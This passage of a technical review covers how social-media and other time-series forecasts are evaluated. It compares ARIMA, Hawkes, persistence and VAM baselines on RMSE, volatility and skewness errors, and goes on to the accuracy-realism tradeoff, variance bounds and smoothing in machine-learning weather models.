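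For each series, they tried 48 combinations of ARIMA settings and kept the one with the lowest RMSE in the validation week. The search took about 12 hours per topic, compared with two minutes for the Hawkes process.

ARIMA had the lowest RMSE in 23 of the 30 series, but the plots showed flaws in its forecasts. Besides the nearly straight lines mentioned earlier, some forecasts repeated an unrealistically regular wave or missed the amplitude by a factor of ten.

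The next table shows the scores for the six combinations of context and platform. Each cell gives RMSE / VE / SkE, calculated after adding up the five topics:

| Data | ARIMA | Hawkes | Persistence | Average of ARIMA and Hawkes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 20,216 / 17,563 / 1.37 | 24,015 / 17,836 / 0.05 | 24,312 / 15,223 / 1.13 | 21,898 / 18,309 / 0.90 |
| Venezuela, YouTube | 128 / 93 / 2.71 | 173 / 104 / 1.65 | 149 / 78 / 1.45 | 148 / 107 / 2.52 |
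| Pakistan corridor, Twitter | 2,083 / 133 / 3.04 | 767 / 447 / 0.29 | 1,055 / 267 / 0.75 | 1,030 / 208 / 3.11 |
| Pakistan corridor, YouTube | 1.54 / 0.74 / 2.75 | 1.57 / 0.47 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 0.33 / 1.50 | 1.52 / 0.62 / 0.93 |
| East Africa, Twitter | 431 / 294 / 3.09 | 734 / 142 / 0.13 | 732 / 213 / 0.08 | 534 / 120 / 0.40 |
| East Africa, YouTube | 2.80 / 2.04 / 3.05 | 3.42 / 0.17 / 1.43 | 3.55 / 0.14 / 1.76 | 2.64 / 0.97 / 1.44 |

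The clearest results are for skewness, where ARIMA has the largest SkE of the three single methods in every row. A straight line and a symmetrical daily wave both have a skewness of zero, so the SkE of a forecast with either shape is the skewness of the data. The persistence baseline's median SkE over the six rows is about 1.3. ARIMA's SkE is higher than the baseline's by at least 1.25 in five rows. In the sixth, Venezuelan Twitter, the gap is only 0.24, which is too small to mean much.

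The volatility results are mixed. ARIMA has the largest VE of the three single methods in only three rows. Ng and colleagues found that it was the worst on this measure for most individual topics, so ARIMA does somewhat better when the topics are added up.

The oddest row is the Pakistan corridor on Twitter, where ARIMA has the smallest VE and by far the largest RMSE. The error in the weekly total explains much of this. ARIMA predicted 3.7 times as many posts as were actually posted that week, and VE doesn't change when the whole forecast is too high. The error in the total doesn't explain how a smooth forecast got its spread approximately right.

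The answer probably lies in the largest of the five topics, a border dispute between China and India. Ng and colleagues say that ARIMA captures volatility well for this topic, but also that its forecast is smooth and shows no volatility. Both can be true because a straight line that rises from 0 to 100 over the week has a standard deviation of 29 but no bursts. The settings that performed best for this topic in the validation week replace the data with their step-to-step changes twice, which lets the model continue a recent trend in a straight line. A steep line would produce both the spread and the excess posts.

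VE doesn't show whether a forecast varied too much or too little, but the fourth column of the table gives some information about this. The standard deviation of an average of two forecasts can't be larger than the average of their standard deviations. If ARIMA and Hawkes had both varied too little in the Pakistan row, the VE of their average would be at least 290, halfway between 133 and 447. It is 208, so at least one of them varied too much. That was probably ARIMA, because the Hawkes forecast contained only about a quarter as many posts as the real data. The same reasoning applies to East Africa on Twitter, where the VE of the average is 120 instead of at least 218, but it's harder to guess which forecast varied too much there.

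In Venezuela, every method missed most of the variation. The test week, 22 to 28 February 2019, included the arrival of humanitarian aid and violent standoffs between protesters and soldiers. The persistence baseline repeated the previous week, which had neither. On Twitter, the square of VE accounts for 75 per cent of ARIMA's MSE, 55 per cent of the Hawkes process's and 39 per cent of the persistence baseline's. No method that uses only past posts could have predicted the aid's arrival, so these figures are weak evidence of which baseline is better in calmer weeks.

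Among the single methods, the Hawkes process has the smallest SkE in four rows and the persistence baseline has the smallest in the other two. One would expect a low SkE from the Hawkes process because it generates clusters of posts. But the clusters come at random times, which raises its RMSE, and a second run of the same fitted model would have different scores. Averaging the Hawkes forecast with the ARIMA forecast halves any burst that only the Hawkes forecast contains. The average has the lowest RMSE of all four methods in two of the YouTube rows, while its VE ranges from the best in the row to the worst.

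There are several reasons not to lean too hard on this table:

- Each context has only one test week. The 30 series therefore come from three weeks, and a single event can affect ten of them at once.
- Large topics dominate the sums. Of the 905,018 tweets in the East African data, 774,284 were about Covid-19.
- Some series are almost empty. The Pakistan corridor had 1,072 YouTube posts and comments in 66 days, or about two every three hours across all five topics, so a handful of comments can change the skewness.
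- Ng and colleagues chose ARIMA's settings by RMSE, the measure on which it then did best. Choosing them by VE might have produced forecasts with a more realistic spread, probably at some cost in RMSE.

The last point also limits what the comparison shows about ARIMA as a method. The smoothness argument applies to any forecaster who aims for a low squared error, and the way the settings were chosen here also favored low squared error.

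### Forecasts for a single day

The VAM studies forecast one day at a time and score each day separately, so they have many more test windows. The study of the Pakistan corridor has 140 (ten topics over 14 days in August 2020), and the Venezuelan study has 378 (18 topics over 21 days). Besides AR, they include MA, which uses only the model's past errors, and ARMA, which combines the two without taking step-to-step changes. The VAM rows show the version that came first overall in each study:

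| Model | Pakistan: RMSE | VE | SkE | Venezuela: RMSE | VE | SkE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAM | 63.8 | 35.8 | 1.07 | 675 | 359 | 0.99 |
| AR | 71.0 | 39.9 | 2.22 | 1,174 | 605 | 1.37 |
| ARIMA | 71.4 | 38.9 | 1.88 | 1,321 | 659 | 1.21 |
| ARMA | 72.6 | 39.5 | 1.66 | 1,069 | 532 | 1.25 |
| MA | 79.3 | 42.8 | 2.13 | 922 | 445 | 1.39 |
| Persistence | 85.6 | 42.5 | 0.96 | 889 | 455 | 0.97 |

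In the Pakistan data, RMSE and SkE give almost opposite rankings of the baselines. AR has the lowest RMSE and the largest SkE, while persistence has the highest RMSE and the smallest SkE. The baselines differ little in VE, which ranges from 38.9 to 42.8, and persistence ranks second to last on it.

The persistence baseline does badly on VE because yesterday's spread can differ from today's. If every hour today has twice as many posts as the same hour yesterday, the standard deviation doubles but the skewness stays the same. Changes in overall activity therefore affect the baseline's VE but not its SkE.

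Copying the previous day is also a noisy way to predict a standard deviation. If a day's standard deviation were equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80, whatever it was the day before, copying would give an average VE of 20. A forecast whose standard deviation is always 50 would give an average VE of 15, and a flat line would give 50. Real days are not independent, so copying will usually do better than this, but a model with a steady, moderate amount of variation can still beat it.

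VAM has a lower RMSE and a lower VE than all five baselines, and on the Pakistan data its SkE is less than half of AR's. This suggests that AR missed predictable patterns and that its misfit was not due only to future uncertainty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because VAM also uses the numbers of new and returning users, activity on other topics and posts on Reddit. The Reddit data can't be the main reason for VAM's lower RMSE, since a version without that data had an RMSE of 63.6.

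VAM still has trouble with bursts. In the Venezuelan data, it beat the persistence baseline on RMSE and VE for all 18 topics, but on SkE for only 11. Mubang shows two days on which VAM missed huge spikes, and finds that its errors were larger on the 20% of series with the highest skewness. VAM's trees minimise squared error (on logarithms of the counts), so some damping of rare peaks is to be expected. Mubang also trained four recurrent neural networks with the same inputs and kind of loss. One had a lower RMSE than VAM's trees (651), and another had a lower SkE (0.84), but none had a lower VE.

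In the Venezuelan columns, ARIMA has the highest RMSE and the highest VE of the five baselines, while persistence has the lowest RMSE. ARIMA therefore does not always combine a good RMSE with too little variation.

Three other models in the same study help explain this. They predict how often each pair of users will interact, then add up the results. Since most pairs do nothing in most hours, these models tend to predict almost no activity. Judging by their errors in the daily totals, they forecast only about a tenth of the posts. A forecast with so few posts can't vary much, so their VEs of 469 to 495 should be close to the average standard deviation of the data. A forecast that varies too little can't have a VE above the standard deviation of the data, but ARIMA's average VE is 659, so its forecasts almost certainly varied far too much on at least some days.

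Two of these nearly empty forecasts had RMSEs of 852 and 854, lower than all five baselines, so an analyst who looked only at RMSE would have preferred them to a copy of the previous day. The problem is obvious from their errors of more than 80 per cent in the total number of posts. Their SkEs of 1.36 and 1.38 are also worse than the persistence baseline's, but their VEs are close to its score of 455.

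All of these studies come from overlapping groups of authors and use data from the same programme. In all of them, copying recent data preserves skewness well. Whether ARIMA varies too little or too much seems to depend on the data and the settings.

### Why persistence looks so strong one day ahead

Ng and colleagues also compared one-day and one-week forecasts. In the one-day forecasts, which each used the real data up to the previous midnight, the persistence baseline beat ARIMA on VE in 28 of the 30 series, on SkE in 28 and on RMSE in only 6. Across all six measures in the study, it won 73 per cent of the comparisons on Twitter and 76 per cent on YouTube. With one-week forecasts, its share fell to just over half on Twitter and 59 per cent on YouTube.

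Some of the improvements are very large. For the topic of travel between Africa and China, the persistence baseline's VE on Twitter was 99 per cent lower than ARIMA's. The VAM studies contain no difference this large, and the two methods had similar VEs on the Pakistan data.

The likely cause is the way the scores were put together. Mubang, who made the one-day forecasts, describes them as a forecast of the same 168 hours in seven pieces. For a test week from Friday to Thursday, the persistence forecast then consists of the real data from the previous Thursday to Wednesday:

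| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
| Forecast | previous Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed |

Six of the seven days appear in both rows. VE and SkE ignore order, so if the evaluators calculated them over the whole week, only the difference between the two Thursdays could affect them. Unless one of those two days was exceptional, the forecast would have nearly the right spread and skewness for any series, however unpredictable. The weekly total would be nearly right for the same reason, and the persistence baseline won 26 of the 30 one-day comparisons on that measure.

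These one-day wins on VE and SkE are therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. Calculating both measures within each day, as the VAM studies do, avoids the overlap. The one-week comparison also avoids it, because the copied week and the test week share no days. RMSE compares individual hours, so the overlap doesn't give the persistence baseline the same advantage on that measure. The baseline lost on RMSE in most series at both forecast lengths.

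### Combining six measures in one score

To get an overall ranking, Mubang and Hall average several measures into the Overall Normalized Metric Error (ONME). Ng and colleagues apply it to RMSE, sMAPE, dynamic time warping, VE, SkE and the percentage error in the weekly total. For each dataset, they divide a method's error on each measure by the sum of all the methods' errors on that measure, as described earlier for VE, and then average the method's six shares.

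On Venezuelan Twitter, for example, ARIMA's error in the weekly total was 35.5 per cent. The four methods' errors add up to 233.1, so ARIMA's share is 0.152. Its other shares are 0.224 for RMSE, 0.233 for sMAPE, 0.204 for dynamic time warping, 0.397 for SkE and 0.255 for VE. Its score is the average of the six shares, 0.244. The average score across four methods is always 0.25, so ARIMA did slightly better than average here.

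Over all six datasets, the persistence baseline has the best ONME, 0.219. The average of ARIMA and Hawkes scores 0.233, Hawkes alone 0.237 and ARIMA alone 0.311. Ng and colleagues call the persistence baseline the overall winner but stress that no method is best on everything.

An ONME is meaningful only within its own comparison. The same VAM forecasts of the Venezuelan data have an ONME of 0.054 in a table with 14 models and 0.156 in a table with six, because each model's share is smaller when there are more models.

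The choice of models can also change the ranking in published data, as it did in the earlier example with three made-up models. On East African Twitter, the average of ARIMA and Hawkes comes first, with an ONME of 0.203, ahead of Hawkes (0.218) and persistence (0.225). If we remove ARIMA from the comparison and recalculate, the average drops from first to last, with a score of 0.358 against 0.320 for Hawkes and 0.322 for persistence. ARIMA's SkE of 3.09 made the others' skewness errors look negligible. Without it, the average's SkE of 0.40 is the worst by a wide margin.

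The equal weights are a second problem. Three of the six measures (RMSE, sMAPE and dynamic time warping) compare the forecast with the data roughly hour by hour, and VE is itself a component of RMSE. Leaving out some of the measures and averaging the remaining published shares gives a different winner each time:

| Method | All six measures | Without the weekly total | Without VE and SkE |
|---|---|---|---|
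| ARIMA | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| Hawkes | 0.237 | **0.216** | 0.271 |
| Persistence | **0.219** | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| Average of ARIMA and Hawkes | 0.233 | 0.239 | **0.228** |

The persistence baseline ranks first because of the weekly total, where its average share of the error is only 0.15. ARIMA would rank just ahead of Hawkes without the two distribution measures, but they put it last, especially SkE, where its average share is 0.47.

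Mubang's dissertation provides an unplanned test of the same problem, because it compares the same ARIMA and persistence forecasts on a slightly different set of six measures. MAE and Normalized RMSE replace sMAPE and dynamic time warping, and a symmetric version of the percentage error replaces the original. For one-week forecasts on YouTube, persistence wins 46 per cent of the comparisons instead of 59 per cent, so the overall winner changes.

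Choosing a baseline for the property that matters therefore makes more sense. Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Experimental evaluation of baselines for forecasting social media timeseries*, the journal version of the study, that using ARIMA as the benchmark could mislead people who want to detect unusual periods of activity, and suggest Hawkes processes for that purpose. Beating ARIMA on SkE is a low standard for a new model, since the persistence baseline usually meets it without any training. Beating the persistence baseline on RMSE is also a low standard, since a forecast of almost no posts can do it.

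## Should a point forecast vary as much as the data?

Many forecasters would object to scoring a point forecast by its spread, because a point forecast reports an average and averages vary less than single outcomes do. VE therefore penalises a forecaster who reports the true conditional mean and rewards anyone who adds noise of the right size. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with them. Over many forecast origins, that forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 and hence a VE of 0.5. Random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the outcomes have a VE of zero, although their MSE is 2.00, compared with 0.75 for the best forecast.

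The arithmetic is correct, so the objection fails only if real forecasts are not conditional means or if their users want something other than an average.

### Variance bounds on rational forecasts

Economists use the same reasoning to test whether a forecaster makes good use of the available information. By the law of total variance, a conditional mean forecast satisfies, at every horizon $h$,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\hat Y_h) + \text{MSE}_h.$$

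Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published the classic test in 1969. It regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. If the slope is 1, the forecasts can't vary more than the outcomes.

Patton and Timmermann (2011) prove in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* that the variance of optimal forecasts can't rise with the horizon, because a forecaster knows less about a date that is further away. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the best forecasts have a variance of 0.81 at one step ahead, 0.35 at five, 0.12 at ten and 0.01 at twenty. By this standard, a forecast that varies as much as the data at long horizons is suspicious.

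The bound can also expose a forecast that is too smooth. In one of Patton and Timmermann's examples, each value is 0.1 times the previous one plus 0.8 times the one before that, plus a random shock. A forecaster uses only the latest value, with the best weight for each horizon. If the series has a variance of 1, the results are:

| Steps ahead | Weight on the latest value | Variance of the forecasts | MSE |
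|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The one-step forecasts should vary at least as much as the two-step forecasts, but they vary far less because the forecaster ignored the value from two steps back, which matters most. Reusing yesterday's two-step forecast would be better.

Patton and Timmermann also tested the Federal Reserve's "Greenbook" forecasts from 1981 to 2000, which covered the current quarter and the next five. For the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, the variance of the forecasts rose with the horizon, and the test rejected optimality. For consumer price inflation, the variance first rose and then fell. With a slightly longer sample, several of the rejections for the deflator disappeared, but Patton and Timmermann still found significant evidence against optimality for all three series they studied.

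Even professional forecasts are not always meant to be conditional means (averages over everything that might happen). Central banks often assume a particular path for interest rates when they make a forecast, and Patton and Timmermann note that the result may then differ from the bank's best guess.

Passing the horizon test proves little because, as Patton and Timmermann point out, forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one would also pass. So would the persistence baseline on a series whose variance doesn't change, because the baseline's own variance is the same at every horizon. But the baseline doesn't satisfy the equation above. Ten steps ahead in the autoregression, its variance of 1.00 and its MSE of 1.30 add up to 2.30 instead of 1.

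In their simulations, when noise grew with the horizon, the horizon test detected it in 45 per cent of samples with four horizons and in all samples with eight. It rarely detected noise of the same size at every horizon. Anyone who wants to detect invented variation therefore needs the outcomes as well as the forecasts.

Hewamalage and colleagues similarly warn against judging a forecast by its visual appeal or by whether it could come true. Their example is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable shock. The best forecast from a single origin is a flat line at the last observed value, even though the series almost certainly won't stay flat. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the flat line has an RMSE of 4 at 16 steps ahead. A simulated random walk from the same starting point looks much more realistic, but its RMSE is 5.7.

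When the forecast origin moves forward with the data, it is easy to make the opposite mistake, because the naive forecast is then a delayed copy of the series and seems to fit very well on a plot. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap. They suggest a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts, which leaves out time, and using ordinary forecast plots mainly as a sanity check.

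### Average or possible future?

The main argument for making a point forecast vary as much as the data is that many users treat it as a possible future rather than an average. They feed it into a simulation, a stress test or a capacity plan. Whether this causes problems depends on what they calculate from it.

In the earlier eight-hour example, a burst of 50 posts comes at an unknown time. One forecaster predicts the conditional mean, 15 posts, for every hour. Another picks an hour at random and predicts the burst there.

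| What the user wants to know | Flat line at 15 | Burst in a random hour | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total posts over eight hours | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Posts above a server limit of 40 an hour | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected MSE, hour by hour | 175 | 350 | – |

Someone who only needs the total can use either forecast. A manager who schedules moderators for each hour, at a cost that grows with the square of the mismatch, should use the flat line because it halves the expected cost. But an engineer who wants to know whether the servers will overload gets the right answer only from the random burst. The burst's timing is probably wrong, but the answer depends on how high single hours go, and the flat line loses those peaks by averaging over possible futures.

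The random burst works well in this example because every possible burst has the same height. If a burst were equally likely to reach 50 or 90 posts, a single realistic path would show the smaller one half the time, and the engineer might buy too few servers. Capacity planning requires many possible paths or a forecast of the peak.

An average forecast is almost useless for heartbeats. In *When2What*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) forecast the next 60 seconds of a patient's electrocardiogram during surgery from the previous 120 seconds. The shape of a heartbeat hardly changes. When they lined up future beats at their true times, beats four to five minutes later still had a median correlation of 0.98 with the patient's earlier ones. The timing is much harder to predict, because small variations in the intervals between beats add up. Over long horizons, models that minimise squared error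 therefore produce a flat line with no visible beats.

Zhang and colleagues' system first estimates how likely a beat is at each moment, then chooses a definite set of beat times, and finally draws a waveform around them. They compared it with a network that also learned to predict beat times but didn't use them to draw the waveform. That network's waveform contained only 72 per cent of the beats it had correctly predicted, compared with 96 per cent for the new system. In experiments on artificial data, they confirmed that keeping the beats sharp raises the squared error when the timing is uncertain.

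This forecast suits its purpose better than a flat line, but its realism could also mislead. Zhang and colleagues score beat times on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than evenly spaced beats with a random start. Their system scored 0.64 over the first ten seconds, but its score fell to zero after about 25 seconds. The rest of the minute is still full of sharp, lifelike beats whose exact times mean nothing, whereas a flattened line would make the loss of information visible.

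Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to ranking models by MSE and MAE alone. They describe research on long-term forecasting as a game in which tiny differences on a few standard datasets decide which model counts as the best. In the sample results table they print, three recent methods have MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on the same task, and they ask what has really improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. They would judge forecasts on three things:

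- **Statistical fidelity**, or how close the forecast is to the observed values.
- **Structural coherence**, such as whether it keeps the trend, the seasonal pattern and the distribution of the data.
- **Decision-level relevance**, or whether it helps with the task it is for.

Their argument can also favour a smoother forecast. They point out that energy planners and traffic managers may care more about a stable trend than about short-term irregularities, and that traders use moving averages that were not designed to minimise forecast error. For such users, a forecast even smoother than the one with the lowest MSE might be better. The paper is mostly an argument, illustrated with forecast plots, and it does not test whether choosing models by the three criteria leads to better decisions. But it makes a good case that the right amount of variation depends on the use. Blau and Michaeli (2017),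 in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, make the same point about restoring blurred or noisy images, and name medical imaging as a field in which accuracy matters most.

### The price of restoring the spread

How much accuracy does a realistic spread cost? The table returns to outcomes with a variance of 1 and a best forecast with a correlation of 0.5, over many origins at one horizon:

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation | MSE |
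|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Constant mean | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Conditional mean, stretched to full spread | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Random draw from the true conditional distribution | 1 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Random draw that ignores the past | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, stretching the forecast means doubling every deviation from the mean, which makes it only as accurate as a constant. Breitung and Knüppel (2017), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast useless once its error variance is no smaller than the variance of the target. The stretched forecast fits that description as it stands, but a user who knows about the stretching can halve the deviations and recover the best forecast.

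A perfect simulator would produce a random draw from the true conditional distribution. The draw's mean squared error is twice that of the conditional mean, because the draw and the outcome vary independently around that mean, each with a variance of 0.75, and the two variances add.

Blau and Michaeli proved that the same conflict exists in image restoration. They measure accuracy by "distortion", the average difference between the restored image and the original. They measure realism by how far the distribution of restored images is from that of natural images. This distance determines how often the best possible observer could tell the two apart. If the distributions are identical, the observer can only guess and is right half the time. Randomly chosen natural photographs would score perfectly on realism but be very inaccurate, like the random numbers in the last row of the table.

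Their result also applies to measures other than squared error. They show that when the original can't be recovered exactly, no distortion measure reliably gives realistic results across different problems. In one example, the true value is −1 or 1 with a probability of 0.4 each and 0 with a probability of 0.2, and the observer sees it with added noise. The estimate with the lowest squared error usually falls between these values. Choosing the most likely value avoids this but never gives 0, even though the true value is 0 a fifth of the time. Forecasters who replace RMSE with another point-error metric therefore can't count on their forecasts having the right distribution.

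Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact price for squared error. They measure realism with a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the differences between sorted values, averages them and takes the square root. If the conditional mean has an MSE of $D^*$ and a distance of $P^*$ from the distribution of the outcomes, then the lowest possible MSE for a forecast with a smaller distance $P$ is

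$$D(P) = D^* + (P^*-P)^2.$$

For bell-shaped distributions with the same mean, the distance is the difference between the standard deviations, so it equals VE. In the table, $D^*$ is 0.75 and $P^*$ is 0.5. Closing the whole gap adds 0.25 to the MSE, bringing it to the stretched forecast's 1.00. The increase grows with the square of the share of the gap closed, so closing the first part adds very little. Closing a tenth of the gap raises the MSE by 0.3 per cent, and closing half raises it by 8 per cent.

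The price also depends on how predictable the series is. For bell-shaped data and a best forecast with correlation $r$, restoring the full spread raises the MSE by a fraction $(1-r)/(1+r)$:

| Correlation of the best forecast | Rise in MSE for full spread | Share of the missing spread that 5% more MSE can restore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39% |
| 0.35 | 48% | 32% |

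The dispute therefore matters most at long horizons, where correlations are usually low.

All these figures assume that the forecaster stretches the best forecast. Adding random noise instead raises MSE much more for the same gain in spread. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who accepts a 5 per cent rise in MSE can restore 39 per cent of the missing spread by stretching, but only 7 per cent by adding noise. The objection that VE rewards invented noise is correct, but stretching improves VE with a smaller rise in MSE. Freirich and colleagues make the same point about image software that draws random samples from the conditional distribution. Such samples have the right distribution but usually a higher squared error than necessary.

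In the eight-hour example, the conditional mean is a flat line, so it has no variation to stretch, and the forecaster can only make the path realistic by guessing when the burst will come. Guessing doubles the expected MSE from 175 to 350, the largest increase theoretically possible for the best realistic forecast.

Making estimates look realistic can add further error when they must be issued one at a time. *Perceptual Kalman Filters* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2023) gives an example with two time steps. The series takes a random value with mean 0 and variance 1, and keeps it for the second step. The person estimating it learns nothing at the first step and the exact value at the second. To look realistic, the first estimate must be a random draw, and the second must repeat it because the real series never changes between the two steps. The second estimate therefore has an MSE of 2, even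 though the right answer is known by then. In video restoration, the same problem can force a program to keep showing a movement it has guessed wrongly, because a sudden correction would look unnatural.

### Near-ties on real data

In practice, nobody knows the conditional mean, and forecasters must choose from a limited number of imperfect models. Green and colleagues tested how much realism forecasters give up by always choosing the model with the lowest MSE. They used nine datasets on energy, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates, took seven series from each, and forecast 200 steps ahead, which gave 12,600 combinations of series and horizon. For each combination, they compared the forecasts from 1,000 origins with the outcomes, using both the MSE and the unsquared Wasserstein distance.

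They then picked the model with the smallest Wasserstein distance among those whose MSE was within 5 per cent of the lowest. The median improvement in that distance was 17.3 per cent. They counted a case as a success if the distance improved by a larger percentage than the MSE increased, and the median success rate across datasets was 30.6 per cent.

The median improvement probably covers only cases in which there was a more realistic alternative within the 5 per cent band, while the success rate covers all cases. That would explain why most cases are not successes even though the typical improvement is 17 per cent and the loss is at most 5 per cent. It would also explain why the traffic dataset PEMS08 has a median improvement of 27.7 per cent but a success rate of only 13.2 per cent. If so, in roughly seven out of ten cases overall, the model with the lowest MSE had no alternative worth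 switching to. Switching can bring real gains, but "frequently", the word Green and colleagues use in their summary, somewhat overstates how often it does.

The result also depends on which models are available. The main experiment used fairly simple models that were given only the last 20 values. In hourly electricity data, 20 values don't reach back to the same hour on the previous day, so some of the missing variation was probably predictable. With a larger set of models that included more modern neural networks, Green and colleagues found median improvements of 9 to 17 per cent on five datasets, and the improvement exceeded 5 per cent in at least two-thirds of cases on each.

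Much of the difference between models came from how they produce forecasts many steps ahead. A direct model predicts all 200 steps at once from the data. A recursive model predicts one step, treats that forecast as if it were an observation, and repeats. Green and colleagues also trained models that predict a whole distribution, from which they took either the mean or a single random draw. The next table shows how often each type came first, averaged over the nine datasets and one simulated system:

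| Type of forecast | Lowest MSE | Smallest Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct point forecast | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive point forecast | 19% | 39% |
| Direct, mean of the predicted distribution | 19% | 2% |
| Direct, single random draw | 0% | 49% |

The random draws behave as the theory predicts, with realistic spread but never the lowest MSE. The recursive models involve no randomness, but their forecasts can still keep oscillating if they have learned a system that does, because each forecast follows a single path. A direct model trained on squared error instead averages over all the futures that followed similar pasts.

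Recursion doesn't guarantee a realistic spread. ARIMA forecasts are also recursive and often settle into a nearly straight line, and in the simple autoregression both approaches lead to the same smooth curve. A realistic spread also doesn't always reduce accuracy. On the weather data, recursive point forecasts had the smallest Wasserstein distance in 92 per cent of cases and the lowest MSE in 38 per cent, more often than any other type.

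Green and colleagues repeated the test with Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon that was trained on many other series and needs no further training. They drew 100 possible paths from each origin, up to 50 steps ahead, and compared single paths with averages of several. They also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the draws vary. The success rate ranged from 32 per cent on exchange rates to 92 per cent on air quality in Beijing, and was at least 69 per cent on seven of the nine datasets. This is much higher than in the main experiment. Chronos may be better suited to the task, but the different temperatures and averages also provide many more near-ties to choose from.

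### What the Wasserstein distance misses

Because the Wasserstein distance ignores order, Green and colleagues checked what it can and can't detect. They compared one run of their Mackey–Glass system with three other series:

1. A second, independent run of the same simulation.
2. The conditional mean.
3. A shuffled version of a run.

A good measure of realism should give a small distance for the independent run and large distances for the conditional mean and the shuffled series. The Wasserstein distance was close to zero for the independent run and grew for the conditional mean as the future became more uncertain. But it was also small for the shuffled series, which had lost the original temporal pattern. Dynamic time warping and other measures that account for order were better at detecting the shuffling, but they were also more sensitive to ordinary forecast errors.

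The gains in the main experiment are smaller on measures that take the order of values into account. With the same 5 per cent tolerance, the median improvement in dynamic time warping was 7 per cent, with a success rate of 10 per cent. Three other measures that compare whole paths showed improvements of 8 to 11 per cent and success rates of 4 to 19 per cent. Accepting a slightly higher MSE therefore mostly improves the spread of the forecast values and makes their path only a little more realistic.

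Another reason a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a realistic line is that Green and colleagues calculate it across many origins at a fixed horizon. The naive forecast would score extremely well, even though it is a flat line from any single origin. An engineer who needs to see bursts within the coming week should also check the spread along each window, for example with VE.

### Choosing within a tolerance band

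Green and colleagues don't want to replace the MSE. They recommend using it to draw up a shortlist:

1. Find the model with the lowest MSE on validation data, which the models haven't seen during training.
2. Keep every model whose MSE is within a chosen tolerance of it, such as 5 per cent.
3. Among these, choose the one with the smallest Wasserstein distance.

For models that predict a whole distribution, they would also reject any candidate whose prediction intervals are less reliable or needlessly wide. This precaution is sensible because in the exchange-rate forecasts, the more realistic choice typically had intervals about a quarter wider. The tolerance should be close to zero if small errors have serious consequences, and can be larger if the forecasts are for scenarios, stress tests or long-term planning.

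The rule resolves much of the original objection. It never rewards pure noise, because random numbers would fail at the second step. It also has an advantage that doesn't depend on realism. Suppose two unbiased forecasts both have an MSE of 0.75 on outcomes with a variance of 1. The first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. The second has a standard deviation of 0.7, so its correlation must be 0.53. Shrinking the second forecast to its best amplitude would lower its MSE to 0.72. In an exact tie like this, the more variable forecast captures more of the predictable pattern.

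With a 5 per cent tolerance, this is no longer certain. Stretching the first forecast to a standard deviation of 0.69 raises its MSE by exactly 5 per cent and, for bell-shaped data, cuts its Wasserstein distance by 39 per cent. That is more than twice the median improvement in the nine datasets, and it requires no new information about the future. A forecaster who applies the rule should therefore also compare the correlations. If the chosen model's correlation is no higher than the lowest-MSE model's, the improvement may come entirely from scaling.

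The success rate in the experiments has a similar weakness, because it compares a percentage change in one quantity with a percentage change in another. A 17 per cent improvement in a tiny distance may not help a user at all, while a 5 per cent increase in MSE could do real harm. The improvements may also be somewhat overstated. Green and colleagues divided each series into training and test data only, so they chose the more realistic model and measured its advantage on the same test windows. Some of those models will have looked better by chance, so a forecaster who uses the rule should confirm the gain on later data.

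## Smooth forecasts in weather, river flow and stock return models

Meteorologists, hydrologists and stock return forecasters have each found that models tuned to squared error produce forecasts that vary too little. The fields differ in how they measure this smoothness, what causes it and how much of it a forecaster could remove.

### Blurred weather maps

Traditional weather models calculate the movement of the air from the laws of physics. Since about 2022, machine-learning models trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, have matched or beaten them on RMSE with a small fraction of the computation. Most of the early ones were trained to minimise squared error, and their maps looked blurred. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) attributes the blurring to training on squared error.

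Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, ran one of these models, Pangu-Weather, from the same starting conditions as ECMWF's physics-based model. Beyond three days ahead, the two had about the same RMSE. To see whether Pangu-Weather owed its score to smoothing, they compared the forecast activity of the two models, which is the standard deviation of a forecast's departures from the normal climate:

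$$\text{Activity} = \sqrt{\overline{\left[(f-c)-\overline{(f-c)}\right]^2}}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast at a place, $c$ is the normal value there, and the bar is an average over the map. Subtracting the normal value matters because every temperature map has warm tropics and cold poles. Suppose three places are normally at 25, 15 and 5 degrees, and today they are at 27, 15 and 3. A forecast of 26, 15 and 4 predicts only half of today's departures from normal, so its activity is half the observed activity. But the standard deviation of its raw temperatures is only 8 per cent too low.

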